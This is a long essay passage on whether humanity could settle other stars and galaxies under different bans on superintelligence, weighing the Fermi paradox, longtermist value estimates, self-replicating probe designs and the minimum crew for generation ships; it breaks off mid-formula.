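In the 2014 chapter, Bostrom imagined a specialized engineering AI that could turn a user's rough description into detailed molecular-scale designs but had no skills in other areas. He recognized that this might not work, because developing a technology also involves interpreting what the user wants, predicting how a design will behave in the real world, dealing with unexpected bugs and getting hold of materials, which may take a wide range of abilities. But his doubt is about what a narrow machine could do alone, and tool AI would work alongside human engineers, who already have those abilities.

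This answer works well on Earth but much less well around another star. Aguirre wants people to be deeply involved in what an AI system is doing and to make the important decisions themselves, which nobody on Earth could do for a machine several light years away. He allows some autonomy if guarantees limit what the system can do. He defines a guarantee as a stated probability of failure with a reason to believe it, ideally a mathematical proof about the program. A probe with such a guarantee might qualify as a tool. But when Aguirre wrote in 2025, people could produce these proofs only for quite short programs and simple properties, and a machine that must mine, build and repair on an unknown world would need long and complex software. If nobody could prove enough about that software, people would have to travel with their tools.

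Two other proposals aim to get the benefits of advanced AI without a single general agent. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, would divide the work among many AI services, each with its own task. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants a "scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not pursue its own goals. Both proposals allow AI far more capable than people, so their strongest versions could count as superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence that covered non-agents would then forbid them.

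Aguirre leaves open the possibility of moving beyond tools to AGI later. He writes that if AGI has some enormous benefit that tools can't provide, almost everyone will still get to enjoy it if humanity waits until AGI is safe. In another chapter, *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, he says AGI might go well if people build it carefully and under control, many parties agree on how to govern it, and they keep it from becoming an uncontrollable superintelligence. He was still arguing for tools in May 2026, on the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*.

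The forum essay *Concrete positive visions for a future without AGI* similarly includes space travel among the things to hope for in a world that goes without AGI "at least for a while", but it still looks forward to someone eventually building AGI safely. One commenter objected that substantial space exploration was probably far off and expected little progress within a lifetime, but did not doubt that people would eventually work out how to colonize distant planets.

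A defense of tool AI as a permanent substitute for superintelligence therefore has to combine arguments that Aguirre and Bostrom made for other purposes. Human scientists with good tools could keep making progress, as Aguirre expects, and a long series of feasible steps would eventually get them to the stars, as Bostrom's 2009 argument implies. But tools would not take those steps on their own, so human institutions would have to keep pursuing the goal, possibly for thousands of years, through wars, changes of government and long periods when most people had lost interest in space.

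## The view that the endowment is out of reach or should not be pursued

Those who think only superintelligence can reach the cosmic endowment and those who think humans could do it with tool AI agree that it can be reached and that reaching it would be good. Anyone who rejects either assumption can support a permanent ban on superintelligence without giving up much on a cosmic scale. Others accept both assumptions but doubt that today's decisions should depend on what happens in other galaxies millions of years from now.

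### The argument from the empty sky

The Milky Way is about 10 billion years old, and most estimates of the time a spacefaring species would need to settle it are around 10 million years. An older species would have had plenty of time, yet astronomers see no sign of one. One answer to this puzzle, known as the Fermi paradox, is that nobody can make the journey. If something stops every civilization from spreading, it will presumably stop humanity too, whatever kind of AI people build.

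Armstrong and Sandberg made the puzzle harder by including other galaxies. They ran their travel calculations backwards and found that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from 2.57 million galaxies. For probes launched five billion years ago at 99% of light speed, the number rises to 388 million. Such early launches are plausible because, by one estimate they cite, three-quarters of the Milky Way's stars that could have planets with complex life are older than the Sun.

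They also doubted that advanced aliens prefer to stay at home, since every faction of every species would have to share that preference. A few enthusiasts would be enough to start an expansion, and so would a persecuted group trying to escape or a government determined to get there before that group. The idea that aliens tend to build superintelligences that kill them also does little to explain their absence, because those superintelligences could launch probes too.

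In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) replied that the paradox comes from false confidence. People usually estimate the number of civilizations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of suitable planets where life begins. They use a single best guess for each factor, as if they knew its value exactly.

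A simple example shows why multiplying averages goes wrong. Suppose the chance of a civilization arising at a star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. If we use the average, 0.1, for every factor, the chance is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilizations and is practically certain to have at least one. But if we let each factor vary over its whole range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low values can make the product tiny.

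The real uncertainty is far larger, especially about how often life begins. Using their own judgment of the evidence, Sandberg and colleagues put the chance that humanity is alone at 52% for the Milky Way and 38% for the observable universe, before considering that astronomers have seen no sign of aliens. Including that fact raises the chance to between 53% and 99.6% for the galaxy and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe, depending on what one assumes astronomers would have noticed by now. The lack of signs mostly changes the estimate of how rare life is, and they concluded that it is only very weak evidence that interstellar travel is impossible.

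The absence of visible settlers in the sky is only weak evidence that settlement is impossible. We would certainly see none if settlement were impossible, but we would also see none if it were possible and no other civilization had arisen close enough, which has at least a 38% chance on the estimates above. Seeing none therefore raises the odds that settlement is impossible by a factor of at most about 2.6. Someone who started out 10% confident that settlement was impossible should end up no more than about 23% confident.

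This reply depends on how little we know about the origins of life and intelligence. Sandberg and colleagues say their conclusion could change if the uncertainty about those early steps covered less than seven orders of magnitude. If astronomers found that life had started independently on several nearby planets, the silence would become more ominous, unless the hard step came later, with complex cells or intelligence.

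Other reasons for pessimism don't depend on counting aliens. Biological crews might not survive the trip. Armstrong and Sandberg called intergalactic dust one of the weakest points in their plan, because travel beyond the Local Group would become problematic if the larger particles were ten times as common as they assumed. The endowment would then shrink from some 20 billion galaxies to 55, though the Milky Way alone has about 250 billion stars. An older civilization may even have filled this region already with hidden probes that stop newcomers from building their own.

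*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) offers another explanation, that no civilization can keep growing exponentially. This would rule out fast expansion through space more clearly than slow expansion, which a longtermist can accept.

If settlement were certainly impossible, the choice between superintelligence and tool AI would make no difference to the endowment. A 23% chance that settlement is impossible hardly affects the choice, because it lowers the expected value of both options by the same proportion. For example, a permanent ban that would lose 40% of the expected value if settlement were certainly possible would still lose 40% of the reduced value.

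### Objections to settling space

Other critics accept that people might settle space but think they shouldn't. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that colonies would endanger humanity, although their supporters see them as insurance against disaster on Earth. He points out that space is already a corridor for long-range bombardment, which in his view has made nuclear war more likely. According to Bleddyn Bowen's review of the book, Deudney complains that many visions of life in space "discount the potential for violence and totalitarianism". Any society able to push asteroids away from Earth, for instance, could also push them toward it.

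*Not so dark skies*, a critical article in The Space Review, reports Deudney's conclusion that people should not settle space at all, or at least not for several centuries. A longtermist could easily accept a delay of several centuries, since waiting 500 years loses only about one part in 11 million of the reachable galaxies. Never settling space is a much bigger demand, and it needs evidence that staying on Earth would turn out better. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2023), written by a self-described adversary of Deudney, calls most of Deudney's book accurate and scholarly but finds little support for that prediction.

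The philosopher Phil Torres took up Deudney's ideas in two articles in 2018. In *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, published in the magazine Nautilus, Torres asked whether the trillions of future lives would be worth living and concluded that colonizing the universe might make human annihilation more likely. In the longer version, quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), Torres calls every second of delay "immensely desirable". Torres expects settlers to evolve into many species with their own cultures, politics and religions. With nobody to keep the peace, they would be at war or in constant fear of one another.

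The Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković answered in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019) that defenders would have an overwhelming advantage, because an attacker would have to send and supply an army across light years while the defenders concentrated their forces at home. There would also be little reason to attack, since even if people had settled 99% of the galaxy's stars, billions would remain undefended and easier to take. Ćirković also considered the galaxy-destroying weapons that Torres imagines. He calculated that tearing the Milky Way's stars apart would take at least ten million years and more energy than converting the entire mass of 3,000 Suns would release.

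These points address attacks motivated by greed better than attacks motivated by fear. An attacker who wants to eliminate a future rival doesn't need to bring anything home, and destroying a settlement may be easier than conquering it. Ćirković also expects minds that are no longer biological to lose the aggression that humans evolved, but he grants that they could still have conflicting goals.

Ćirković is more convincing when he says that Torres's argument applies on Earth as well as in space. People who stayed on Earth could also change themselves into very different beings, and they would live within easy reach of one another's weapons. To prevent that, someone would have to suppress human diversity on Earth, by force if necessary. Ćirković adds that if humans leave the galaxies alone, aliens may take them and treat their own kind, or us, no better. This last reply is much weaker if there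 are no aliens within reach, which Sandberg and colleagues consider quite likely.

*We the Living* (Ćirković 2026) responded to a different group of critics, who object when advocates of space settlement speak for humanity as "we". John Traphagan asked which humanity space colonization would save. Other critics have pointed out that the direct beneficiaries would be the settlers and their descendants, while everyone left on Earth would still die in a global catastrophe. Ćirković replied that extinction would destroy all of humanity, so it makes sense to ask whether a refuge would work before asking who should be in it. He compared settlement to the eradication of smallpox, which people supported as a benefit to the whole species long after the disease had disappeared from their own countries.

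The dispute matters for whether people would ever agree to pay for the ships, but it matters less for a longtermist's estimate of the endowment's value, because longtermists count future people regardless of who their ancestors are.

Some people who prioritize preventing suffering are even more pessimistic about space colonization. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, thinks it is more likely to increase total suffering than to reduce it, though he would let others pursue it in exchange for stronger safeguards. Kovic (2021), in *Risks of space colonization*, calls it humanity's best chance of long-term survival but warns that some of its risks could cause harm far outweighing all the good humanity could ever achieve.

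If expansion could be worse than nothing, the choice between superintelligence and tool AI still matters. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be a benefit if it kept people at home, and evidence that people could reach other galaxies with tool AI would be bad news, because the ban would then not keep them there. The choice is irrelevant only if a settled universe would be worth about as much as an empty one.

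A more moderate position is to use most of the cosmos but leave some of it alone. Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, propose preserving Earth and its surroundings for the life that already exists and rearranging everything else into whatever has the most moral value. They present this as a compromise between people who want to keep the world roughly as it is and people who want to make it as good as possible, and think it might prevent a war between them.

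The compromise would give up very little, even if the preserved region were the whole Milky Way, as Baum and Owe suggest it could be. If we simply count galaxies, that is one of 20 billion, about as many as humanity loses through a little over three months of delay. A permanent ban might therefore still forfeit nearly as much as it would without the compromise. Superintelligence might matter more under this proposal, since rearranging galaxies in the best possible way probably takes more intelligence than living in them.

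Baum and Owe also consider preserving the entire cosmos, on the grounds that natural processes have value even where nothing is alive. On this view, a ban that kept people on Earth would forfeit nothing. They doubt the view because Earth seems so much more valuable than any dead planet we know of.

### How much weight a remote forecast can bear

Even if the endowment is reachable and worth having, perhaps nobody today can predictably affect what happens to it. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, tested this objection by comparing two ways to spend a million dollars. Public health programs in poor countries would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life. He assumed that spending the money on reducing existential risk instead would raise the chance that civilization survives the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion.

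He calculated the expected value of this second option as

EV = p × ∫ (vₑ + vₛ · n(st)) · e^(−rt) dt

Here *p* is the change in the chance of survival, *vₑ* is the value civilization produces on Earth each year, and *vₛ* is the value it produces each year around every other star it has settled. Settlement starts a thousand years from now and spreads at speed *s*, so after a further *t* years it has reached the *n(st)* stars within a distance of *st*. The last term is the chance that nothing has yet canceled the effect of the original spending, if such events happen at a rate of *r* a year. A later catastrophe that destroyed civilization anyway would cancel it, as would another intelligent species taking humanity's place.

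The number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time, but the chance that the effect survives falls exponentially, which eventually outweighs the growth. The value of the spending therefore depends on how much settlement happens before then. Tarsney assumed that settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light and that the average star supports 300 million people.

| Canceling events | Value compared with health spending | Time by which 99% of the value has arrived |
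|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 years | 0.0003 times | 10,000 years |
| One in 7,400 years | Equal | 74,000 years |
| One in 100,000 years | 33,000 times | 1 million years |
| One in 1 million years | 47 million times | 5.6 million years |

The break-even rate for canceling events is about 0.000135 a year, or one event in 7,400 years. Below that rate, making canceling events ten times rarer can multiply the value by as much as 10,000. At a hundredth of the speed of light, the same formula breaks even at about one event in 42,000 years, so a slower civilization has to be considerably safer. If people never leave Earth, the break-even rate falls to 0.000000012 a year, or one event in about 83 million years. Longtermism is therefore much harder to defend if nobody can reach the stars.

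Tarsney assumed a constant rate of canceling events. Many people expect the rate to fall once humanity has spread out, though the philosopher David Thorstad has argued against counting on that. Nobody knows the rate, but a small chance that it is very low is enough to favor the longtermist option. If there is one chance in a thousand that humanity settles the stars, and one in a thousand that canceling events then happen only once in a million years, spending on existential risk is worth at least 47 times as much as spending on health. Tarsney was uneasy about relying on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, and he judged the objection serious but "not fatal".

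His example concerns a tiny change in the odds, whereas a permanent ban on superintelligence could change them by whole percentage points. On his assumptions, even if a canceling event happens every thousand years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth about 1.7 trillion years of healthy life. That is about five times what eight billion people have left if they each live another 40 years. If a canceling event happens every century, the gain is only about 6 billion years, far less than people alive today have left. Uncertainty about the far future therefore makes the choice between superintelligence and tool AI matter less, but the choice is negligible only if almost nothing people do now will last.

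A later government could lift a ban on superintelligence, but it could not reverse extinction caused by one. Tarsney suspects that later generations can undo changes to institutions more easily than they can undo extinction. If a ban has one chance in a thousand of ending each year, there is a 95% chance that it will end within 3,000 years, and a delay of that length loses less than a millionth of the reachable galaxies.

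## How much intelligence a self-replicating probe needs

Most plans for settling other galaxies, including the one by Armstrong and Sandberg, rely on self-replicating probes, because shipping a whole industry to every star would take far too many resources. Nobody has built such a probe, so arguments about how intelligent it would have to be rely on theoretical designs. If a probe needs more than human intelligence to copy itself around an unfamiliar star, a permanent ban on superintelligence closes this route to the cosmic endowment. If a fixed program could do it, even ban (b), which forbids all autonomous, general-purpose AI agents, might leave the route open.

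### One mission, step by step

Freitas (1980) designed a self-replicating probe mission in enough detail that later designers still start from his paper, *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*. He enlarged Daedalus, the British Interplanetary Society's design for an uncrewed flight past Barnard's Star, so that it could stop there and reproduce. The ship has a mass of 10.7 million tons, nearly all of it fusion fuel, and carries a 443-ton "seed" of robots and machinery. Barnard's Star is six light years away, so a message to Earth and its reply would take twelve years in total.

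The flight lasts about 50 years. Repair robots replace parts as they fail, and software has to spot each fault, find the spare and work out what the ship can do without. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) proposes switching off a probe's main AI between stars, because there is no starlight to power it and because this may protect it from some radiation damage. The system that maintains the ship during the cruise would therefore have to be fairly simple.

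Braking takes precise timing but little judgment. Engineers can calculate the maneuver before launch, and the ship can correct it from its own measurements, as an autopilot does. It is harder to ensure the engines still work after decades without use, or after millions of years on the way to another galaxy.

Next the probe needs a site. Freitas wanted a giant planet with an atmosphere to supply fuel and a moon about 100 kilometers across to supply metals. Astronomers would have studied the system before launch, so the probe would mostly check and rank candidates people had already found.

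Local surprises start to matter in mining and refining. Freitas's finished factory digs up almost four tons of ore a second and feeds it to about 124 refineries. Roughly two-thirds of that ore goes to obtaining molybdenum, which is scarce on such a moon. He noted that redesigning the ship around more common elements could cut its mass or its copying time by a factor of ten or more. People at home can decide this and have centuries to do so. But the ore may still differ from what they expected, and Hein and Baxter consider adapting the design to local resources the main challenge for a replicating probe's AI. General methods make this easier. For example, sintering, which fuses powder with heat, may produce weaker parts, but it works on many kinds of rubble, whereas each high-purity metal needs its own process.

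Separate kinds of robot then make, assemble and transport the parts, while a central computer schedules the work and responds to breakdowns. Inspection robots check samples at every stage, from the mineral content of the ore to flaws in finished parts. Finally the factory loads the new ship with fuel and a copy of the instructions, and the computer picks a target, presumably from a list.

Skilled people on Earth already do most of these jobs, or similar ones. A large enough team of human engineers with the same equipment could probably run the factory, so the probe seems to need at most human-level ability. It is unclear how far below that level a machine could be and still manage all the jobs together for a thousand years.

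### Asking home and waiting

When something unexpected happens, today's spacecraft usually enter a safe mode and wait for orders. Hein and Baxter rule this out. They are right about a ship approaching a double star at high speed, but less convincing about a factory on an airless moon, where very little is urgent. Freitas's seed takes 500 years to grow into a factory and another 500 to build the first new ship. In that time, a probe at Barnard's Star could request instructions more than 80 times, waiting for each reply before sending the next request.

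Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, built a whole plan around this kind of supervision. His probes travel at only 1% of the speed of light. Each colony of machines reports to the one that launched it, up to 100 light years away, and receives instructions in return. Every century the oldest colonies ask Earth whether to continue, and if they hear nothing for 1,000 years they tell the others to build no more probes. The speed at which this wave of exploration spreads is

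vₑ = h / (T + h/vₚ)

where *h* is the length of each hop, *T* the time needed to build new probes and *vₚ* the speed of a probe. With hops of 100 light years and a building time of 1,000 years, the wave moves at 91% of the probes' own speed. It covers the galaxy in about 10 million years, a delay that loses about 0.2% of the reachable galaxies on Ord's figures.

Under supervision, the software doesn't have to solve every problem, as long as it detects the ones it can't solve and stops without breaking anything. This is still hard, since a program may not recognize a situation as unfamiliar, but it is much easier than inventing a new way to refine ore.

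Supervising a probe in another galaxy would be impractical because replies would take too long. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light years away, so a probe there would wait at least five million years for an answer to a question. A probe in a more distant galaxy might wait billions of years, and beyond some distance the expansion of space would prevent any reply from reaching it. The first probe to land in another galaxy must therefore solve problems using only what it brought.

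### Three designs and one disagreement

Published designs differ greatly in size. In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) examined how much of itself a probe could copy with existing or near-term technology. Their probe would stay within the solar system, taking its materials from asteroids and its power from sunlight.

| Design | Mass of the part that copies itself | Share made from local material | Control |
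|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas | 443 tons | All of it | Onboard computers at least ten times as complex as those of Daedalus |
| Armstrong and Sandberg | 30 grams | All of it | An AI included in the 30 grams |
| Borgue and Hein | 70 kilograms | About 70% | Partly from Earth |

Armstrong and Sandberg use Freitas's machine to set a cautious upper limit of 500 tons, and describe the machine as needing only "basic AI". Freitas called for more. The Daedalus computers were already supposed to be capable of "lateral thinking and intuition", and his probe's computers had to be far more complicated. Borgue and Hein think that running a factory on this scale would take something like AGI. Barlow, considering a similar factory, thought it would take great skill within narrow limits but not human-level initiative and judgment.

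Barlow roughly agrees with Hein and Baxter about the machines' everyday work, but they disagree about the exceptions. Barlow's examples are routine questions, such as what an asteroid is made of and whether robots can move it to the factory. Hein and Baxter stress that complex systems behave in unexpected ways, which would require someone or something to improvise. Nobody knows how often this would happen, because nobody has run such a factory, even on the Moon.

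Sending more probes could make up for some lack of intelligence. Freitas thought good maintenance might keep a factory going for 5,000 years, long enough to launch nine ships. The population then grows as long as more than one in nine of them reproduces. Barlow's factories launch at least 1,000 probes each, so a success rate slightly above one in 1,000 would be enough. A fixed program that could cope only with common kinds of asteroid might therefore still spread through a galaxy. Extra probes help if failures are due to local conditions, but a shared design flaw could stop every probe.

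Armstrong and Sandberg argued for the 30-gram replicator by comparison with nature, without drawing up a parts list. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram, and an acorn is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making more acorns. They imagined a replicator that moved like a centipede and extracted minerals as roots do. They calculated that DNA can store about 10²¹ bits per gram, so the AI and its blueprints would weigh no more than a few grams.

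But storing a mind is much easier than running one. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, nearly 50 times as much as the whole 30-gram replicator, so there is no natural example of human-level intelligence that light. The replicator could get around this by landing with a simple program, building solar collectors and a computer, and only then starting up the mind it had carried as data. It would then have to complete the early steps, when it is smallest and most fragile, without much intelligence.

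### Why the last 30% is hard

Replication closure is the share of a system's parts that it can make without supplies from home. Borgue and Hein's 70-kilogram probe could make about 47 kilograms of each copy from asteroid material, mainly frames, mechanical parts and the bodies of its mining and printing equipment. The other 23 kilograms would come from Earth and include computers, sensors, radios and solar cells. The probe would set out with spare sets of these parts and pass one set to each copy until they ran out.

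That is good enough for exploring the solar system. Borgue and Hein estimated that, counting only launch costs, their design would become cheaper than ordinary probes after about 17 copies, or after 7 if closure rose to 75%. But settling the galaxy with one such probe for each of the Milky Way's 250 billion stars would take nearly six billion tons of electronics from home.

The remaining parts are difficult because carrying chips is much easier than copying the machines that make them. Borgue and Hein found that 3D printers for electronics weighed over 100 kilograms, more than their entire probe, and that reproducing the printers would require elaborate equipment. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) likewise calls nearly full closure vastly easier than full closure, because making electronics takes heavy, high-tech equipment that would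 use up much of a young space industry's resources.

Freitas ran into the same problem when he aimed for 100%. He assumed that a kilogram of chip-making robots would make about a billionth of a kilogram of chips per second, over 1,000 times less than robots doing heavy manufacturing. At that rate, the seed would have needed 709 tons of robots to make chips and as many again to assemble them into circuits, but its total mass was only 443 tons. He therefore had half the machines set aside for this work spend the first 267 years making more of their own components, then convert the enlarged stock to electronics. Even so, more than a third of the seed's mass was for producing electronics.

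The main obstacle to building a self-replicating probe is manufacturing. People with ordinary human intelligence already run chip factories, but those factories depend on a huge supply chain that no one has shrunk to a few hundred tons. Borgue and Hein also cite immature AI as an obstacle, because they doubted that software could manage a large factory without people. Intelligence would help design a smaller factory, but human engineers and tool AI could do that work on Earth.

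Engineers could also test the two problems separately. NASA's 1980 summer study, which *Replicating systems concepts* (1982) summarizes, proposed a self-replicating factory on the Moon that people would control remotely. Freitas (1981) described a version that would grow from a 100-ton seed. Radio signals reach the Moon in just over a second, so people could supply all the judgment while engineers tested whether the machines could reach full closure. If that succeeded, engineers could hand decisions to software one at a time and see where it failed. They could also begin with something simpler than a replicator and use each generation of equipment to build a better one, as *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* recommends.

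A less intelligent probe might even be easier to copy. A fixed control program could run on slow chips with larger transistors, which can be made with less precise equipment than the chips that run large AI models. The probe would work more slowly, but it would have centuries to finish its work.

### Explorers, Philosophers, Founders and Ambassadors

Much of the argument about how intelligent a probe must be is really about different missions. Hein and Baxter separate four.

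| Type | What it does | What its AI needs |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer | Carries out a science program that people planned in advance | Image recognition and scheduling, much like existing spacecraft |
| Philosopher | Forms and tests its own hypotheses, and may build smaller probes or copies of itself | The ability to learn and to plan in unfamiliar conditions |
| Founder | Builds habitats, alters planets and may raise the first human settlers | A broad range of abilities at or above human level |
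| Ambassador | Makes contact with extraterrestrial intelligence | Language, social and ethical understanding |

They compare these types with a measure of general intelligence from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, which adds up how well a machine π would do across many environments and goals:

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · V

Here ν(μ) is the weight given to environment μ, γ(g, μ) is the weight given to goal *g* in that environment, and *V* is how fully the machine is expected to achieve the goal there. For an Explorer trained only on our solar system, Hein and Baxter assume that *V* falls to nearly zero in a sufficiently different environment, so its total score does too. Similarly, an acorn can turn soil into a tree without understanding chemistry, but it can't grow on bare rock.

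Hein and Baxter hold that an agent must pursue its own agenda. They don't count a simple Explorer as one, because people fix its objectives before launch and it can barely adapt. They conclude that most missions don't need AGI, since narrow but very capable software could do the separate tasks, but that a Founder does.

A probe that only copies itself is harder to classify. Hein and Baxter discuss self-replication under the Philosopher, but in their list of capabilities only the Founder can identify resources, process them, construct things and test the results. A replicating probe needs the Founder's industrial skills but doesn't need the Philosopher's curiosity. It also doesn't have to keep anyone alive, which makes its task much more forgiving than building a habitat, where a failure that would only delay a factory could kill the people inside.

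Hein and Baxter suggest a Gödel machine for the Philosopher. This is a program that rewrites any part of itself, including its goals, whenever it can prove that the change will raise its score. Such a program might improve until it broke even ban (a), and Hein and Baxter ask how anyone could make sure it did no harm. A machine that copies a finished design does not need to rewrite itself in this way.

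The Ambassador is the only probe for which superhuman intelligence might be useful. Hein and Baxter argue that a probe could not prove that an alien AI more capable than itself was safe. But a smarter probe might still meet something smarter than itself, and the problem arises only if there are aliens to meet.

### What has changed since these designs

Hein (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization*, estimated the weight of a computer as powerful as a human brain. He assumed the brain performs 10²⁰ operations a second. At the performance of the supercomputer he started from, the hardware would have weighed four million tons. He assumed a 100,000-fold improvement by 2050, which gave a 40-ton computer and a 260-ton probe, including solar cells and radiators. Hein and Baxter repeated the forecast in 2018 and expected the mass to fall to dozens of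 tons by 2060.

Progress has been much faster for the kind of arithmetic that AI uses. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 AI chips that reached customers around the start of 2025, weighs about 1.4 tons and can perform roughly 3.6 × 10¹⁷ eight-bit operations a second. About 280 cabinets, weighing less than 400 tons in total, would reach Hein's figure. This comparison overstates the improvement, because scientific supercomputers normally do more precise arithmetic. But AI doesn't have to simulate a brain, and models with a trillion parameters run on a fraction of one cabinet. Memory has improved even more. Freitas set aside 54 tons for six copies of the probe's instructions, each a little over a terabyte, and one copy now fits on a memory card. Shielding all this from radiation would add mass, but the weight of the computer no longer looks like a serious obstacle.

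The software has also changed. Barlow wrote that AI had advanced far more slowly than early optimists supposed, and Borgue and Hein thought it was at an early stage even for navigation and landing. AI agents can now turn a plan for a substantial software project into a working program, testing and correcting it along the way. In December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover followed routes on Mars that a general-purpose AI model had planned, although the model ran on Earth and engineers checked the plans before sending them.

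Being able to write software is still far from being able to run a refinery, where a mistake can destroy the only furnace. Robots are also further from full self-replication than programs are. The self-replicating robots that Borgue and Hein reviewed in 2020 assembled their copies from prefabricated parts, so they did not have to mine or refine materials or make chips.

Recent progress makes ban (a) look less restrictive for this purpose, since agents of about human level are no longer speculative. That progress helps less under ban (b), which would forbid those agents. Ban (b) would still allow tool AI that helps people write and check the probe's program in advance, and people could spend centuries testing that program on the asteroids.

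### Keeping the copies the same

A probe design might gradually change over a thousand generations of copying. Bostrom argues that the software can be kept from mutating with error-correcting code, which stores information with enough redundancy that a computer can find and repair damage. Freitas used a simple version, in which the computer reads two copies of the instructions and checks a third whenever they disagree.

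Suppose each bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of going wrong before the next copying. A single set of Freitas's instructions, about nine trillion bits long, would then contain about 9,000 errors. If the probe carries three independent copies and uses the majority value for each bit, an error gets through only when the same bit fails in two of them, about once in 37,000 generations. With five copies, an error would get through about once in 11 trillion generations.

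*Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) objects that perfect software is not enough. Machines cut, weld and weigh with limited accuracy, so a slightly inaccurate probe may build a less accurate one, and its descendants may eventually fail to reproduce even though the program is unchanged. This would be a serious problem if each probe copied its parent's parts. A probe that works from the original blueprint can check every part against it, and can calibrate its instruments against standards that are the same everywhere, such as the wavelengths of light that atoms emit. Errors then accumulate only if inspection misses them. Some papers have claimed that replicating probes must die out after a certain number of generations. Ashworth (2022) reexamined this claim in *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered*, considering growth rates, propulsion and the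 size of the starting industry.

Exploring the galaxy would also take fairly few generations of probes. Barlow estimated about 1,000, with some 400 billion factories in all. He cited Wiley's observation that a human body goes through far more cell divisions in a lifetime, about 10¹⁶. Some of those divisions lead to cancer, so the comparison is only partly reassuring. Barlow added other precautions, including built-in generation limits and scouts that took fewer resources to build and could not reproduce.

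He also suggested that limiting the probes' intelligence might be desirable even if people could build human-level machines. He didn't elaborate, but one good reason is that a learning machine can reach new conclusions even when error-correcting code preserves its stored data. A mind that starts as an exact copy may think quite differently after 1,000 years alone. A fixed program will follow the same rules in the thousandth generation as in the first, which makes it easier to test and less likely to escape control. But it will fail in places where a cleverer probe would have adapted.

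### What each ban would allow

None of these designs needs superintelligence to copy itself. Under ban (a), people could put human-level agents aboard to deal with whatever the agents encounter. A factory full of such agents running very fast might count as a superintelligence by MIRI's definition, but a probe that has centuries to work could use fewer agents and run them slowly.

Ban (b) is harder to apply. A self-replicating factory is an agent in the ordinary sense and not a tool, however simple its program, because it senses its surroundings and acts on them for centuries to achieve a goal. But ban (b) forbids only general-purpose agents. A probe that builds one design by a fixed set of methods, and stops when those methods fail, would be narrow in much the same way as the chess program Stockfish. If the probe could invent industrial processes for materials nobody had foreseen, regulators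 would have good grounds for calling it general-purpose.

So ban (b) probably permits the kind of probe that could spread through the Milky Way with occasional advice from home. It may well forbid the kind most likely to succeed in another galaxy, where no advice can arrive in time. If people learn to make digital minds, a narrow probe could get around this by carrying emulated people as data. It would only have to survive, land and build a computer large enough to run them, and they could then improvise. Success is much more doubtful for a narrow program working alone in another galaxy, although sending many probes to each galaxy would improve the odds.

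Under ban (c), which also forbids digital minds, narrow probes could still build factories and perhaps habitats around other stars, but there would be nobody to live in them. Hein and Baxter discuss growing settlers from frozen embryos, which would require machines to raise the first generation to adulthood without human adults. They doubt that anyone yet understands child development well enough to replace parents. A machine that could do it would need the broad social abilities that ban (c) rules out, so living people would have to make the journey.

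## Whether people could make the voyage without such probes

A ship full of people can do what a self-replicating probe does, because people have children and can build more ships. Armstrong and Sandberg counted such a ship as a self-replicating probe, but they preferred small machines because the ship would weigh thousands of tons, accelerate slowly and have many social problems. Still, no version of the ban forbids people from traveling, so a crew is the obvious fallback if narrow probes can't do the job alone.

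### Speed and size

Proxima Centauri, the nearest star, is 4.2 light years away. At 1% of the speed of light, the trip would take 423 years, according to *HERITAGE* (2017), the first in a series of papers by the astrophysicist Frédéric Marin. Only distant descendants of the original crew would arrive on such a vessel, known as a generation ship. At 200 kilometers a second, roughly the speed NASA's Parker Solar Probe reaches as it falls past the Sun, the trip would take 6,300 years.

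*World ships* (Hein, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reviews the largest designs. All of them would travel at 1% of the speed of light or less and rely on fusion engines, which nobody has built. One would house 100,000 people in rotating rings. It would weigh 10 million tons empty, or 100 tons per person, and carry another 50 million tons of propellant. More than 90% of the empty mass is radiation shielding. At that ratio, Armstrong and Sandberg's "thousands of tons" would be enough for only a few dozen people, so whether people could make the voyage depends heavily on how small a crew can be.

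### The smallest crew

*Computing the minimal crew* (Marin and Beluffi, 2018) simulates the 6,300-year trip on a ship with room for 500 people. The program tracks everyone on board year by year. It randomly selects who dies, pairs unrelated men and women aged 32 to 40, and checks whether each woman conceives. While the ship has fewer than 450 people, women may have three children on average. Above that number, women may not conceive until deaths make room. In year 2500 of the trip, a disaster kills 30% of the crew.

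Marin and Beluffi simulated 100 voyages for each size of starting crew. About half the voyages succeeded with 50 people, at least 94% with 68, and all of them with 98. Success depended on flexible birth rules. When they fixed the average at two children per woman and allowed births only between the ages of 35 and 40, even a starting crew of 14,000 died out after about 1,300 years.

The figure of 98 is less secure than it looks. A hundred successes in a hundred runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, and the simulated disaster struck long after the population had grown to fill the ship. Marin and Beluffi themselves call 98 a lower limit, because their program leaves out mutation and genetic drift, the loss of gene variants by chance. The textbook formula for the share of genetic diversity that survives drift is

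share remaining = (1 − 1/2N)ᵗ

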